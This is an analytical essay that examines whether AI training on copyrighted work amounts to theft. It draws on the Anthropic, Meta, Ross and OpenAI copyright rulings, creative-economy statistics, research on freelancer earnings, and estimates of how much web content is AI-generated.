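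News publishers apply the same reasoning to chatbots. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their October 2026 brief, which describes articles and chatbot answers as having the same purpose, delivering news to readers. The publishers also argue that, after the Warhol decision, a copier needs a reason for taking the particular material it copied. They say OpenAI's and Microsoft's own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to generalise.

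Alsup had already dealt with a similar objection about books. He accepted that Anthropic could have managed without them, for instance by paying staff writers to produce examples of good prose. But he wrote that the copying only had to be reasonably necessary, and since a model needs billions of words, using any one book was about as reasonable as using any other. Oddly, this means that the more works a company copies, the less it has to justify copying any one of them.

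The argument about purpose seems strong when a novel helps train a coding assistant, and weaker when an article helps a chatbot answer questions about the events it covers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a similar position in New York, arguing that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

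The companies add that their models normally write new text, so the copies stay inside the company, much as Google's full scans did. Sag argues that judges should assess how transformative a model is by what it produces under realistic conditions. Authors and publishers can reply that copyright includes a separate right to make copies. Alsup pointed out that even in the Sega case, which AI companies often cite, the judges confirmed that copies made along the way can infringe even if the finished product does not. A company whose model produces harmless outputs therefore still needs a fair-use defence, although its defence is much stronger. Courts also need evidence of how harmless the outputs are, and findings about one model may not hold for another.

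Finally, authors lose the licence fees they could have charged. The companies say this loss doesn't count, because copyright doesn't give anyone the right to control a market for transformative uses. They add that counting it would be circular, since anyone who sues over unlicensed copying can say they lost the price of a licence. Both San Francisco judges agreed with the companies.

The Copyright Alliance answers that a robust market for training licences already exists, and it lists deals made by news organisations, record companies and a picture agency. It also has a useful precedent. In 1994 the New York appeals court counted lost licence fees against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Sag replies that a licence bought for access, or to avoid a lawsuit, doesn't establish a broader market. The Alliance seems right that the market exists, but this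 helps its case only if the use isn't transformative, so the dispute about fees mostly depends on the dispute about purpose.

### Bartz v. Anthropic: lawful training, unlawful library

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic had set out to collect "all the books in the world". In 2021 one of its founders, Ben Mann, downloaded a pirated collection of 196,640 books and then at least five million more copies from the pirate library LibGen. The company downloaded another two million from a different pirate library in 2022.

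In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of printed books, many of them used, which Anthropic scanned and destroyed.

Alsup considered the training, the scanning and the pirated library separately. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and found that three of the four fair-use factors favoured Anthropic. Only the nature of the works, which were creative and expressive, counted against it.

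The authors lost this part of the case even though Alsup assumed they were right that the models had memorised books almost word for word, that training would lead to an explosion of competing works, and that a market for training licences could develop. He gave more weight to the filters Anthropic had put between the model and the public, and to the fact that the authors did not allege that its chatbot, Claude, had ever given a user infringing text. If it had, he wrote, they "would have a different case".

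Alsup compared the authors' worry about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival books. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* called the analogy absurd, because no child writes at the speed or scale of a generative model. The objection is fair on economic grounds, but Alsup was making the legal point that copyright exists to encourage original works and doesn't shield authors from competition. A faster competitor doesn't obviously change that.

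Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a narrower reason. Each digital copy replaced a printed one that the company owned and then destroyed, and there was no evidence that the company shared the digital copies with outsiders.

Alsup rejected the fair-use defence for Anthropic's pirated library. Anthropic had kept the files even after deciding not to train on some of them, so he treated the library as a separate use from training and found that every fair-use factor weighed against it. He doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the company trained on the files immediately and then deleted them. But he decided the case on the narrower ground that Anthropic had kept a general library, so a company that pirates books only to train on them may still be able to argue fair use.

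He also used the artists' word, writing that Anthropic "stole" the works for its library and that buying copies later would not absolve it of "liability for the theft".

Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies, but Anthropic settled before it took place. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion for the 482,460 works on the eventual settlement list. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the largest recovery ever in a copyright case.

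Alsup has since retired. His successor in the case, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, heard the final motions in May 2026 and approved the settlement on 20 July. She granted only part of the lawyers' request for fees and expenses (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). According to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (2026), she also overruled all 53 objections to the settlement.

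Fortune (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 per book, which Silicon Canals notes is before costs. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last in September 2027. By mid-April, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91%. Several objectors have appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware.

Anthropic is paying the $3,000 for having downloaded and kept pirated copies, not for training on the books. Alsup's ruling that the training was lawful still stands. According to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, the deal closes the case without setting a precedent. No appeals court will review Alsup's ruling on training in this case unless the settlement fails.

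### Kadrey v. Meta and the theory of market dilution

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training Llama on books from pirate libraries. Meta had tried to buy licences from publishers but gave up after finding it harder than expected.

Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was transformative and that lost licence fees didn't count against fair use, but he disagreed about piracy. He judged Meta's downloads by their ultimate purpose, which was training, and so found them transformative too. He allowed that the result could differ if authors showed that Meta's downloads had helped the pirate libraries, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but these authors had no such evidence.

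They disagreed more sharply about competition. Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren an "inapt analogy", because one person with a language model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He set out a theory that lawyers now call market dilution. Under this theory, a company copies books to train a model, and people then use the model to write large numbers of similar books, which needn't copy a sentence from anyone. Readers buy some of these instead of human-written books, or never find the human-written ones among them. Authors earn less and have less reason to write, which is the harm copyright is supposed to prevent.

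He expected the damage to vary. AI-written biographies would probably not hurt sales of Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, which is on many reading lists, but they could hurt lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson. He thought romance and spy novels were vulnerable, and news and gardening guides more so. He did not expect AI-written books to hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but he thought they might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

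Sag had discussed this kind of harm in a 2024 article, which Chhabria cited for the distinction between direct and indirect substitution. But Sag argued there that indirect harm shouldn't count unless the outputs themselves infringe, and Meta made the same argument. In his 2026 brief, Sag calls individual rights "a poor fit" for speculative and collective harms, although he allows that a narrower kind of indirect substitution might count in some circumstances.

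The objection is serious because if a thousand AI-written romances appear next month, leaving any one author's novel out of the training material would hardly have changed them, so it is hard to say that copying her book caused her loss. Chhabria has a partial answer, because the Supreme Court tells judges to ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. That question covers copying books in general, so one novel's tiny contribution matters less.

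Chhabria also made the theory hard to prove. He wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which companies trained models only on uncopyrighted books, and such models might also write passable romances. An author therefore has to show the extra damage from training on copyrighted work. Chhabria thought this training probably does make models better at writing books, but it would be difficult to measure how many sales a particular author loses because of it.

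The thirteen authors left market dilution out of their complaint and mentioned it only briefly later, relying on an expert who discussed articles about AI-written books on Amazon. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama could write such books, whether any of them competed with Silverman's memoir, and how many sales they took. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on the authors' sales shortly after the company released Llama 3.

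The plaintiffs' argument that Llama reproduced their books also failed, because neither side's expert could get the model to produce more than 50 words of any book, even with prompts designed to extract them. Google won the Google Books case even though readers could piece together as much as 16% of a book from snippets.

So Meta won, in a ruling that Chhabria admitted might be "in significant tension with reality". He wrote that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments", and that he would have sent the question to a jury if they had offered any real evidence of dilution. The decision covers only the thirteen plaintiffs. Other judges don't have to follow his predictions about other cases, but later plaintiffs could learn from them what evidence to look for.

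Dilution is also the legal version of the press release's claim that AI-made works will compete with the originals until creators can't afford to make new ones. Chhabria found this plausible and discussed it at length, but he ruled against the authors, who had presented no evidence for it.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: the first appeal

Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions in plain language by showing passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone is free to copy. To get examples of good and bad answers for training, Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant".

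Many of the questions came from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and the memo writers turned thousands of them into questions. The appeal concerned 2,243 headnotes for which the trial judge had found the memo's question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

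The Third Circuit ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material was fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly with their owner. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

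AI companies can read the decision narrowly because Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative and created no new expression. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) had called this an important caveat when the trial judge ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025, and Alsup distinguished that ruling on the same ground in Anthropic's case. He thought a closer comparison with Claude would be a program trained on legal documents to produce new legal writing. The Third Circuit is also not generally hostile to technology companies. *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* (Robertson, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the court found that the company UpCodes had made transformative use of copyrighted technical standards.

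Rights holders read the Thomson Reuters decision broadly. Before the ruling, the law firm Stevens & Lee had predicted in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* that a win for Thomson Reuters would lend significant weight to the suits against OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Kevin Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance made the same case after the decision in the title of his piece, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

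The facts support this reading more than the word "non-generative" might suggest. Ross's search engine showed users passages from court opinions, never the headnotes. If harmless outputs were enough for fair use, Ross should have won. It lost because it had used Westlaw's material to build a substitute for Westlaw. The trial judge had also seen it that way, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*.

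The risk to a generative AI company therefore depends on what its product replaces. Claude is not much of a substitute for a thriller by Andrea Bartz. A chatbot trained on newspaper articles that answers questions about the news is closer to Ross's position, as The New York Times will presumably argue. Still, the Ross decision doesn't bind judges in New York or California.

Some critics think the court went wrong before it reached fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody may own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote that restates a point of law in one sentence is an obvious candidate. If the critics are right, the case should have ended there, without a ruling on training.

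### The OpenAI cases in New York

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, three months before The New York Times did. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined about a dozen similar suits, including these two, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Rijo reports that the publishers alone claim rights in 10.8 million works, and they want damages for each article.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Microsoft argued in its motion that training the model behind its Copilot assistant on books and news is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. The authors filed their own motion.

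On 6 November Stein allowed 56 friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders file to advise a judge. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, lists who took which side:

- **For the authors and publishers:** the Copyright Alliance, the News/Media Alliance, the Association of American Publishers, the RIAA with the National Music Publishers' Association, SAG-AFTRA with the Writers Guilds, PEN America and ProPublica. The filmmaker Ken Burns, the actor Ashley Judd and the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined briefs on this side.
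- **For OpenAI and Microsoft:** EFF, Public Knowledge, Authors Alliance, the American Library Association, the technology trade groups CCIA and NetChoice, the investor Khosla Ventures, and the image and video companies Midjourney and Runway. The former senator Rick Santorum joined a brief on this side.
- **For neither side, or undeclared:** the Wikimedia Foundation, Sag and his fellow law professors Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, and the talent agency Creative Artists Agency with the Human Consent Foundation.

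The two trade bodies that founded the Human Artistry Campaign are on the first list. Cate Blanchett, who signed the declaration, and the director Steven Soderbergh joined the talent agency's brief. The brief says that it advocates no outcome, but it argues that training licences are workable, which Hendrix rightly says favours the plaintiffs. Public Knowledge and the Foundation for American Innovation, which each employ one of the slogan's two main critics, filed for OpenAI.

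Librarians and some authors support OpenAI, mostly because they rely on fair use themselves, so the split is not simply between creators and technology companies. A ruling that narrows fair use for AI training could also restrict a library that scans books for search or a scholar who analyses thousands of novels by computer.

On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings in its favour, including one from the United States government, and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". The excerpts include one from Sag, although he supports neither party. OpenAI left out the briefs supporting the publishers and the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which was divided.

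Stein has not yet had to choose between Alsup's approach and Chhabria's, and he isn't bound by either. He does have to follow the appeals court in New York, which decided both the Google Books case and the Texaco case, so each side can cite a binding precedent. He could rule for one side on everything, or find that the facts about market harm are in dispute and send them to a jury. He could also rule that the training is fair use but that the way ChatGPT fetches articles to answer questions is not. The motions were still undecided when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

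### How much of "plain and simple" survives

The rulings support the artists' phrase best on piracy. Alsup called Anthropic's downloads theft and ruled that fair use did not excuse the library it built from them. The declaration also accuses companies of acting without regard for copyright law, and the evidence in his order closely fits that accusation. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of acquiring books properly. Staff later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but the company kept the files. But two days after Alsup's ruling, a judge in the same courthouse excused similar downloads by Meta.

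The rulings on training, the campaign's subject, contradict its description of the practice as stealing. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both held that training a language model on books without permission was fair use, so it was not infringement in those two cases. Ross did infringe by training a direct competitor on Westlaw's summaries, but the Third Circuit did not rule on models that generate text.

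"Simple" is harder to defend, because both rulings depended on the facts. Alsup would have faced a different case if Claude had given its users the authors' text, and Chhabria would have sent Meta's case to a jury if the authors had presented sales evidence. Chhabria is probably closest to the signatories' view, since he thinks companies will generally have to pay for what they train on, but he still ruled for Meta, which hadn't paid.

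## What does the worth of America's creative industries prove?

Official statistics broadly support the artists' claim that America's creative community is "the envy of the world" and a source of jobs, growth and exports. The press release, as Allegro printed it, also claims that unlicensed training "destroys incentives for the creation of new content" and predicts a world with "no news, no art, no films, no music, no videos". The size of the creative sector is not evidence for either claim. The coalition would need to show that AI reduces what creators earn, and that licence fees would restore enough of that income to keep them working.

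### Measuring the creative sector

The newest official figures are for 2023. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Arts and Cultural Production Satellite Account, U.S. and States, 2023* (2025), from the federal agency that calculates gross domestic product (GDP), puts arts and culture at 4.2% of the economy. No update is due. In February 2026 the agency announced that it would in effect stop publishing the account, according to Córdova (2026), in *Why Did the US Stop Tracking Its Trillion-Dollar Creative Economy?*

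The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), a coalition of trade associations that includes the RIAA and the Association of American Publishers, uses much higher figures. They come from *Copyright Industries in the U.S. Economy* (Dutra and Stoner, 2025), a report the IIPA commissioned from two consultants. The report measures the "core copyright industries", whose main purpose is to create, produce, distribute or exhibit copyrighted material.

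| 2023 | Official arts account | Core copyright industries |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | $1.17 trillion | $2.10 trillion |
| Share of GDP | 4.2% | 7.66% |
| Jobs | 5.4 million | 11.6 million |
| Sales abroad | $91.3 billion in exports | $272.6 billion in foreign sales, from selected industries |

Software explains much of the gap. The government's statisticians count only the part of each industry's output that they class as arts and culture. According to *ACPSA Industry Key 2023*, a guide to the account, that part was 31.5% of publishing and 1.7% of computer systems design. Dutra and Stoner's core industries, by contrast, include "software in all formats".

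They report the core as a single total, but other figures allow a rough estimate of software's share. IPWatchdog's *Latest USPTO Study on IP-Intensive Industries Shows Increasing GDP and Job Levels* (2026) gives the patent office's figures for 2024: $380 billion for software publishing and $522 billion for computer systems design and related services. Software publishing alone would be about 18% of the core total. If the core also includes all of computer systems design, the share rises to about 43%.

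Dutra and Stoner report that about two-thirds of the core's value in 2022 also belonged to what the government calls the digital economy, which excludes digital music production and e-books. Microsoft, a defendant in the New York cases, is one of the world's largest software publishers, so the industry's total for the creative sector includes some of the business of a company that the sector is suing.

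The official account is narrower, but it too counts more than artists' work. Its largest industry is web publishing and streaming, at $181.5 billion, and it also includes libraries, florists and art classes in public schools. Arts and culture make up a larger share of the economy in Washington state, the home of Microsoft and Amazon, than in California or New York, mostly because of publishing and retail. Independent artists, writers and performers added $43.9 billion nationwide, less than 4% of the arts total.

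The job counts differ for another reason. The official count of 5.4 million covers wage and salary workers, so it leaves out most self-employed artists. Dutra and Stoner's source includes business owners and seasonal workers. Under an older method, the same series of industry reports gave only 5.7 million core jobs for 2017.

Sales abroad are probably the best test of "the envy of the world", because foreign customers have no patriotic reason to buy American films. The National Endowment for the Arts' *The U.S. Arts Economy in 2023* (2025) shows a trade surplus of $36.8 billion in arts and culture. The industry's figure of $272.6 billion in foreign sales is less useful because it includes software and covers products made and sold abroad as well as exports. Dutra and Stoner compare it with the exports of other industries, such as drugs and chemicals, which makes the copyright industries look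 stronger than a like-for-like comparison would.

A comparison with China also favours the signatories. Cao (2025) reports in *Copyright industry exerts influence on China's economy* that China's copyright industries produced $1.38 trillion in 2024, or 7.46% of GDP. The nearest American equivalent, which includes related businesses such as television manufacturing as well as the core copyright industries, was $3.37 trillion in 2023, or 12.31% of GDP. Both totals include software and come from bodies with an interest in reporting large numbers, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that America leads.

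### Soft power

The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" around 1990 to describe a country's ability to get what it wants by attracting others rather than by threatening or paying them. The entertainment industry gives the United States soft power only if people abroad like American culture and this makes them or their governments more willing to cooperate with the United States.

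There is good evidence that people abroad like American entertainment, but much weaker evidence that this helps the United States get its way. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 16 other advanced economies, typically about seven in ten people rated American entertainment as above average or the best in the world, while typically fewer than one in five thought American democracy was a good example for other countries. People can evidently enjoy American films without admiring American politics, though the survey didn't directly test influence, since a government might cooperate for many reasons.

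Even if films and songs win America influence, they do so because people abroad watch and hear them, whether or not AI companies paid to train on them. Unlicensed training would weaken soft power only if it led Americans to make fewer or worse films and songs. So the claim about soft power depends on the claim about incentives.

### The incentive theory of copyright

An author may spend years on a novel that anyone can copy in seconds. If rivals could freely sell copies, they would push the price down towards the cost of copying, and the author would struggle to earn enough to make up for the time she spent. Copyright lets her charge more for a limited period, so she has a reason to write the book. The U.S. Constitution allows Congress to grant exclusive rights for this purpose, "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts".

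The theory also implies that a new exclusive right is worth having only if it leads people to create enough work that they wouldn't otherwise have made, because such rights make books more expensive for readers and force later creators to ask permission. The law review article *The New Art Forgers* (2026) uses this reasoning against Chhabria's idea of market dilution. It argues that treating works as harmful because they compete, even when they copy nothing, would stifle human creativity as well as AI, since human authors compete with each other in the same way.

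Suppose a writer will write a book only if she expects to earn at least $50,000 from it. She expects $60,000, but competition from AI cuts that to $40,000, so she gives up. A licence fee of $10,000 would change her mind, but $3,000, about what Anthropic is paying for each pirated book, would not be enough.

In general, let R be the income she expected, L the amount that AI costs her, C the least she would accept and F the licence fee. The fee saves the book only if

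R − L < C ≤ R − L + F.

The fee doesn't produce another book if her remaining income is already enough for her to write it, or if her income is too low for her to continue even with the fee. Paying her may still be fair in both cases.

The press release's argument therefore holds only if AI output replaces human work, rather than adding to it or helping people make more. Creators' incomes must also fall far enough that some of them stop creating, and the fees must be large enough to bring many of them back.

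### What has happened to creators' work

The clearest evidence that AI replaces human work comes from freelancers, because online marketplaces keep records of jobs and payments. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) compared freelancers in writing jobs on the marketplace Upwork with those in less exposed occupations, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The writers' contracts fell by about 2% and their monthly earnings by about 5%, relative to the others. Image generators had a similar effect on freelancers in artistic jobs. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse.

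Two studies from 2025 looked at demand, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises both:

- Demirci and colleagues found that job postings for writing and coding that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual work. Postings for image creation fell by 17%.
- Teutloff and colleagues found significant falls in demand for writing and translation, with the steepest in short jobs. Where AI complements human skills, as in machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled workers but fell for novices.

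The drop in postings is much larger than the drop in earnings that Hui and his colleagues found, but job advertisements and earnings aren't directly comparable. Some freelancers also left the platforms when work declined, which would leave more work for those who stayed.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) gives some idea of how the replacement happens, based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 were in both groups. A graphic designer said AI now takes 15 minutes at most to make a logo that used to take three to five days. Thirty interviews can't measure lost income, but they show that freelancers are often competing with other freelancers who use the same software.

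Most work sold on online marketplaces is short and made to order. A company can easily have a chatbot write a product description, but a reader who wants the next George Saunders novel probably won't accept one from a machine. Studies of these marketplaces therefore provide little evidence about novelists, and most of the people who signed the advertisement don't bid for jobs like logo design.

Employees have fared better than freelancers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including journalism and marketing. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of them, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But the data ended in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Danish employees are also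 harder to let go than a freelancer on a three-day contract.

News publishers depend on readers clicking through to their sites, and AI summaries can remove the need to click. In 2025 the Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to pages without one. The study was observational, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, who studied traffic and hiring at news publishers, found a moderate fall in traffic after August 2024 but no evidence yet that AI was replacing editorial staff.

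The evidence on musicians' incomes consists mostly of forecasts. In December 2024 CISAC, a confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, published a study predicting that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. CISAC's members would benefit from licensing, and such a projection depends heavily on how readily listeners accept AI-made music, so the study doesn't prove that incomes have fallen.

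Falling income in the arts isn't always due to AI, either. SMU DataArts' *National Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 11,000 American non-profit arts organisations, shows that their earnings from tickets and other sales have fallen by 27% since 2019, after inflation. The analysts attribute the strain to a slow recovery from the pandemic and to rising costs. The official arts account shows that the value added by independent artists, writers and performers fell by 11.9% in 2023. That was the first full year after ChatGPT's release, but Hollywood's writers and actors were also on strike for much of it, and the fall only returned the group to roughly its 2019 level.

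So AI replaces some human work, mainly in commissioned writing, translation and images, and some freelancers earn less as a result. It is much less clear that people are making less original work overall, because none of these studies measured that. They also didn't test whether licence fees would bring anyone back.

### Competition and unpaid use

Suppose an AI company pays for every picture it trains on. Its model can still draw a logo in seconds, and a client who used to hire an illustrator stops calling her. She loses the same commission she would have lost if the company had paid nobody, because the harm comes from competition with AI, which would continue under licensing.

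Unpaid use does a different harm by depriving the illustrator of a fee. If she was entitled to charge, she suffers this harm even if she keeps her clients and her income rises. This is the better basis for the campaign's demand, but it is a claim about fairness and doesn't show that creators will stop creating.

The press release treats the two harms as one when it warns of developers "stealing" works to make "AI-made copies that compete directly with the original". A licence would end what the coalition calls stealing but leave the competing works on the market. The fee would make up for some of the damage, but only to people whose work is in the training material. The incentive theory is largely about new creators, such as an illustrator who leaves art school next year. She has no back catalogue to license, yet she faces the same competition.

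AppleInsider put this point more bluntly when the campaign began, arguing that the recording industry isn't trying to protect musicians from AI and "just wants to get its cut of the blood money, too". A record company could indeed profit from licences while AI music took work from its performers.

Licensing could still reduce competition from AI indirectly. If developers owed a royalty on every image or song a model produced, AI output would cost more and human work would lose fewer customers. A single payment for training would have less effect, since the developer would owe the same amount however many images it sold. Creators could also refuse to license their work, but a great many would have to refuse before clients noticed a difference.

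### Why the sector's size doesn't settle the policy

Arts groups have used the official figures as an argument for years. NASAA's *Why Partnerships and Data Matter to the Future of the Arts* (2026), from the association of state arts agencies, cites the $1.17 trillion, the jobs and the trade surplus as evidence that the arts are "an essential American industry". Rushton (2026), in *Culture's share of Gross Domestic Product does not matter for arts advocacy*, argues that the arts' share of GDP has no implications for cultural policy, though he took part in early discussions about setting up the arts account and regrets its end. When advocates point out that the arts are bigger than agriculture, Rushton replies that this shows how successful agriculture is, since Americans can feed themselves with a small part of their economy, and doesn't mean that food matters less than the arts.

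He was writing about public funding, but the point applies equally to copyright. A total measures what an industry produces under the present rules. To judge a licensing rule, Congress would need to know how much more or less the industry would produce with it. If licensing raised the value of arts and culture by 1%, it would add about $12 billion a year, but Congress can't tell from the $1.17 trillion total whether licensing would have that effect or none.

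In *Intellectual property and the U.S. economy in 2024*, patent office economists Miller and Kolev (2026) calculated that industries which rely heavily on patents, trademarks or copyright produced $11.4 trillion in 2024, but cautioned that they "cannot isolate IP's impact from other factors". IPWatchdog nevertheless described the GDP and jobs in its headline as "attributable to IP rights". The largest industry in the study, housing and other real estate, produced $830 billion and was included because of its trademarks, though Americans would presumably still live in houses if estate agents had no trademarks.

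The industry's own total of $2.1 trillion is even less suited to measuring what licensing would achieve. When a software company pays a newspaper for its archive, the money moves from one core copyright industry to another, so the total hardly changes, even if the payment saves the newspaper. AI companies can likewise cite their own enormous spending, but that shows just as little about whether they should pay for what they train on.

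## Does unlicensed training cause slop, deepfakes and misinformation?

AI has made slop, deepfakes and false news much cheaper to produce, and developers trained many of the leading models on work they had no permission to copy. In its press release, the coalition treats this copying as the reason production became cheaper, and says licensing would help.

If developers had trained the same models on the same works but paid every owner, people would probably still publish most of the same slop, deepfakes and misinformation, so the missing licences probably didn't cause most of it. However, some licences carry conditions that would make such material harder to publish.

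### From training to a feed full of slop

The coalition's claim needs four steps:

1. A developer copies a very large amount of work and trains a model on it.
2. The model can then produce passable articles, songs or videos for almost nothing.
3. People use it to publish in bulk, for advertising money, royalties or political influence.
4. Platforms recommend the results to their users, and often pay the people who uploaded them.

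Licences directly affect only the first step. Whether they make any difference later depends on what they cost and what they forbid.

*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video, estimates that people generate about 6.2 billion AI videos a year. If the video companies paid $1 billion a year for licences and passed the full cost on to users, each video would cost about 16 cents more. That might stop someone who makes thousands of videos that hardly anyone watches, but not someone whose videos usually earn a few dollars each. In music, streaming services pay very roughly a third of a cent per play, so an uploader would need about 300 plays to recover a $1 licence charge on a song. A fraudster can get those plays with software that streams songs automatically.

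A record company can also attach conditions to a licence. It might require a developer to block imitations of named singers, or to keep every song inside the developer's app. Udio agreed to keep songs inside its app when it settled a lawsuit with Universal in October 2025, and it stopped letting users download them. This is the most direct way a licence could reduce slop, because users can't easily upload a song to Spotify if they can't download it. But a licence binds only the companies that sign it, and anyone with a good enough computer can still run an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers the developer has published.

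Even if enough owners refused to license their work to make the models worse, slop doesn't require a very good model.

The third and fourth steps are older than generative AI. *After One-Click Video* (2026), by a team of professional video makers, notes that more than ten years ago "content farms" were already choosing topics by advertising prices and producing cheap articles from templates. This didn't require infringing anyone's copyright.

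With AI, the same team that used to spend five days on a five-minute animated science video can now make three to five in a day, with a person checking each one. In the method that spread in autumn 2026, a language model writes a program that draws every frame, so no video generator is needed. This is awkward for the coalition's argument, because film studios could have licensed all their footage, or withheld it, without affecting these videos.

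In *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, Hopke (2026) puts much of the blame on how technology companies distribute content. She argues that they program their recommendation algorithms to favour material that provokes strong emotions, and reward the people who make it. Platforms could change both practices without any change in copyright law.

### How much slop is there?

Slop is low-quality AI-generated content published in bulk, but quality is hard to measure. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) lists common complaints, such as overused words, little information for the length, and answers broken into lists. It also notes that people call some human writing slop and don't consider plenty of AI writing slop. Popularity isn't a reliable measure of quality either. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how ordinary users talk about slop, suggests that AI videos may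 work as a kind of digital kitsch, with bright colours and quick cuts that are hard to look away from. Most researchers therefore count AI-made content without assessing its quality.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, dating from 2019 to August 2026, from Common Crawl, a public archive that AI developers also use for training. They ran detection software on the pages and corrected for its errors. They estimated how often it raised false alarms from pages that predate ChatGPT, which contained almost no AI text, and how much AI text it missed from test collections of known origin. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval: 22.9% to 24.4%). The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January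 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

Much of this probably isn't slop, even though it sounds close to the coalition's "avalanche". The two groups of websites with the fewest important links pointing to them accounted for 79% of the growth, and the examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. A salon owner who uses a chatbot to tidy up the description of her services isn't polluting anything. Among the few hundred most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, the share was 11.6%. It was about 6% on .gov and .edu pages and 29.5% on .com pages.

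Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports a much lower figure from the same archive. Analysts ran one of the same detectors on 490,000 English-language pages and found significant signs of AI on about 9% of .com pages in the first half of 2026. Pew's *Signs of AI authorship are less common in .edu and .gov domains* reports that the detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in early 2021, well before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't account for much of the 9%. The gap between 9% and 29.5% probably comes mostly from where each team drew the line on AI editing and from the correction that only Visokay and colleagues made.

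Pew Research Center also reports that over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI. But it notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and that those with a date aren't a random sample of the web.

Newspapers use less AI than commercial websites in general. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had identified more than 1,200 sites that pose as news organisations but have little or no human oversight. This count doesn't show what share of the news these sites produce or how many people read them.

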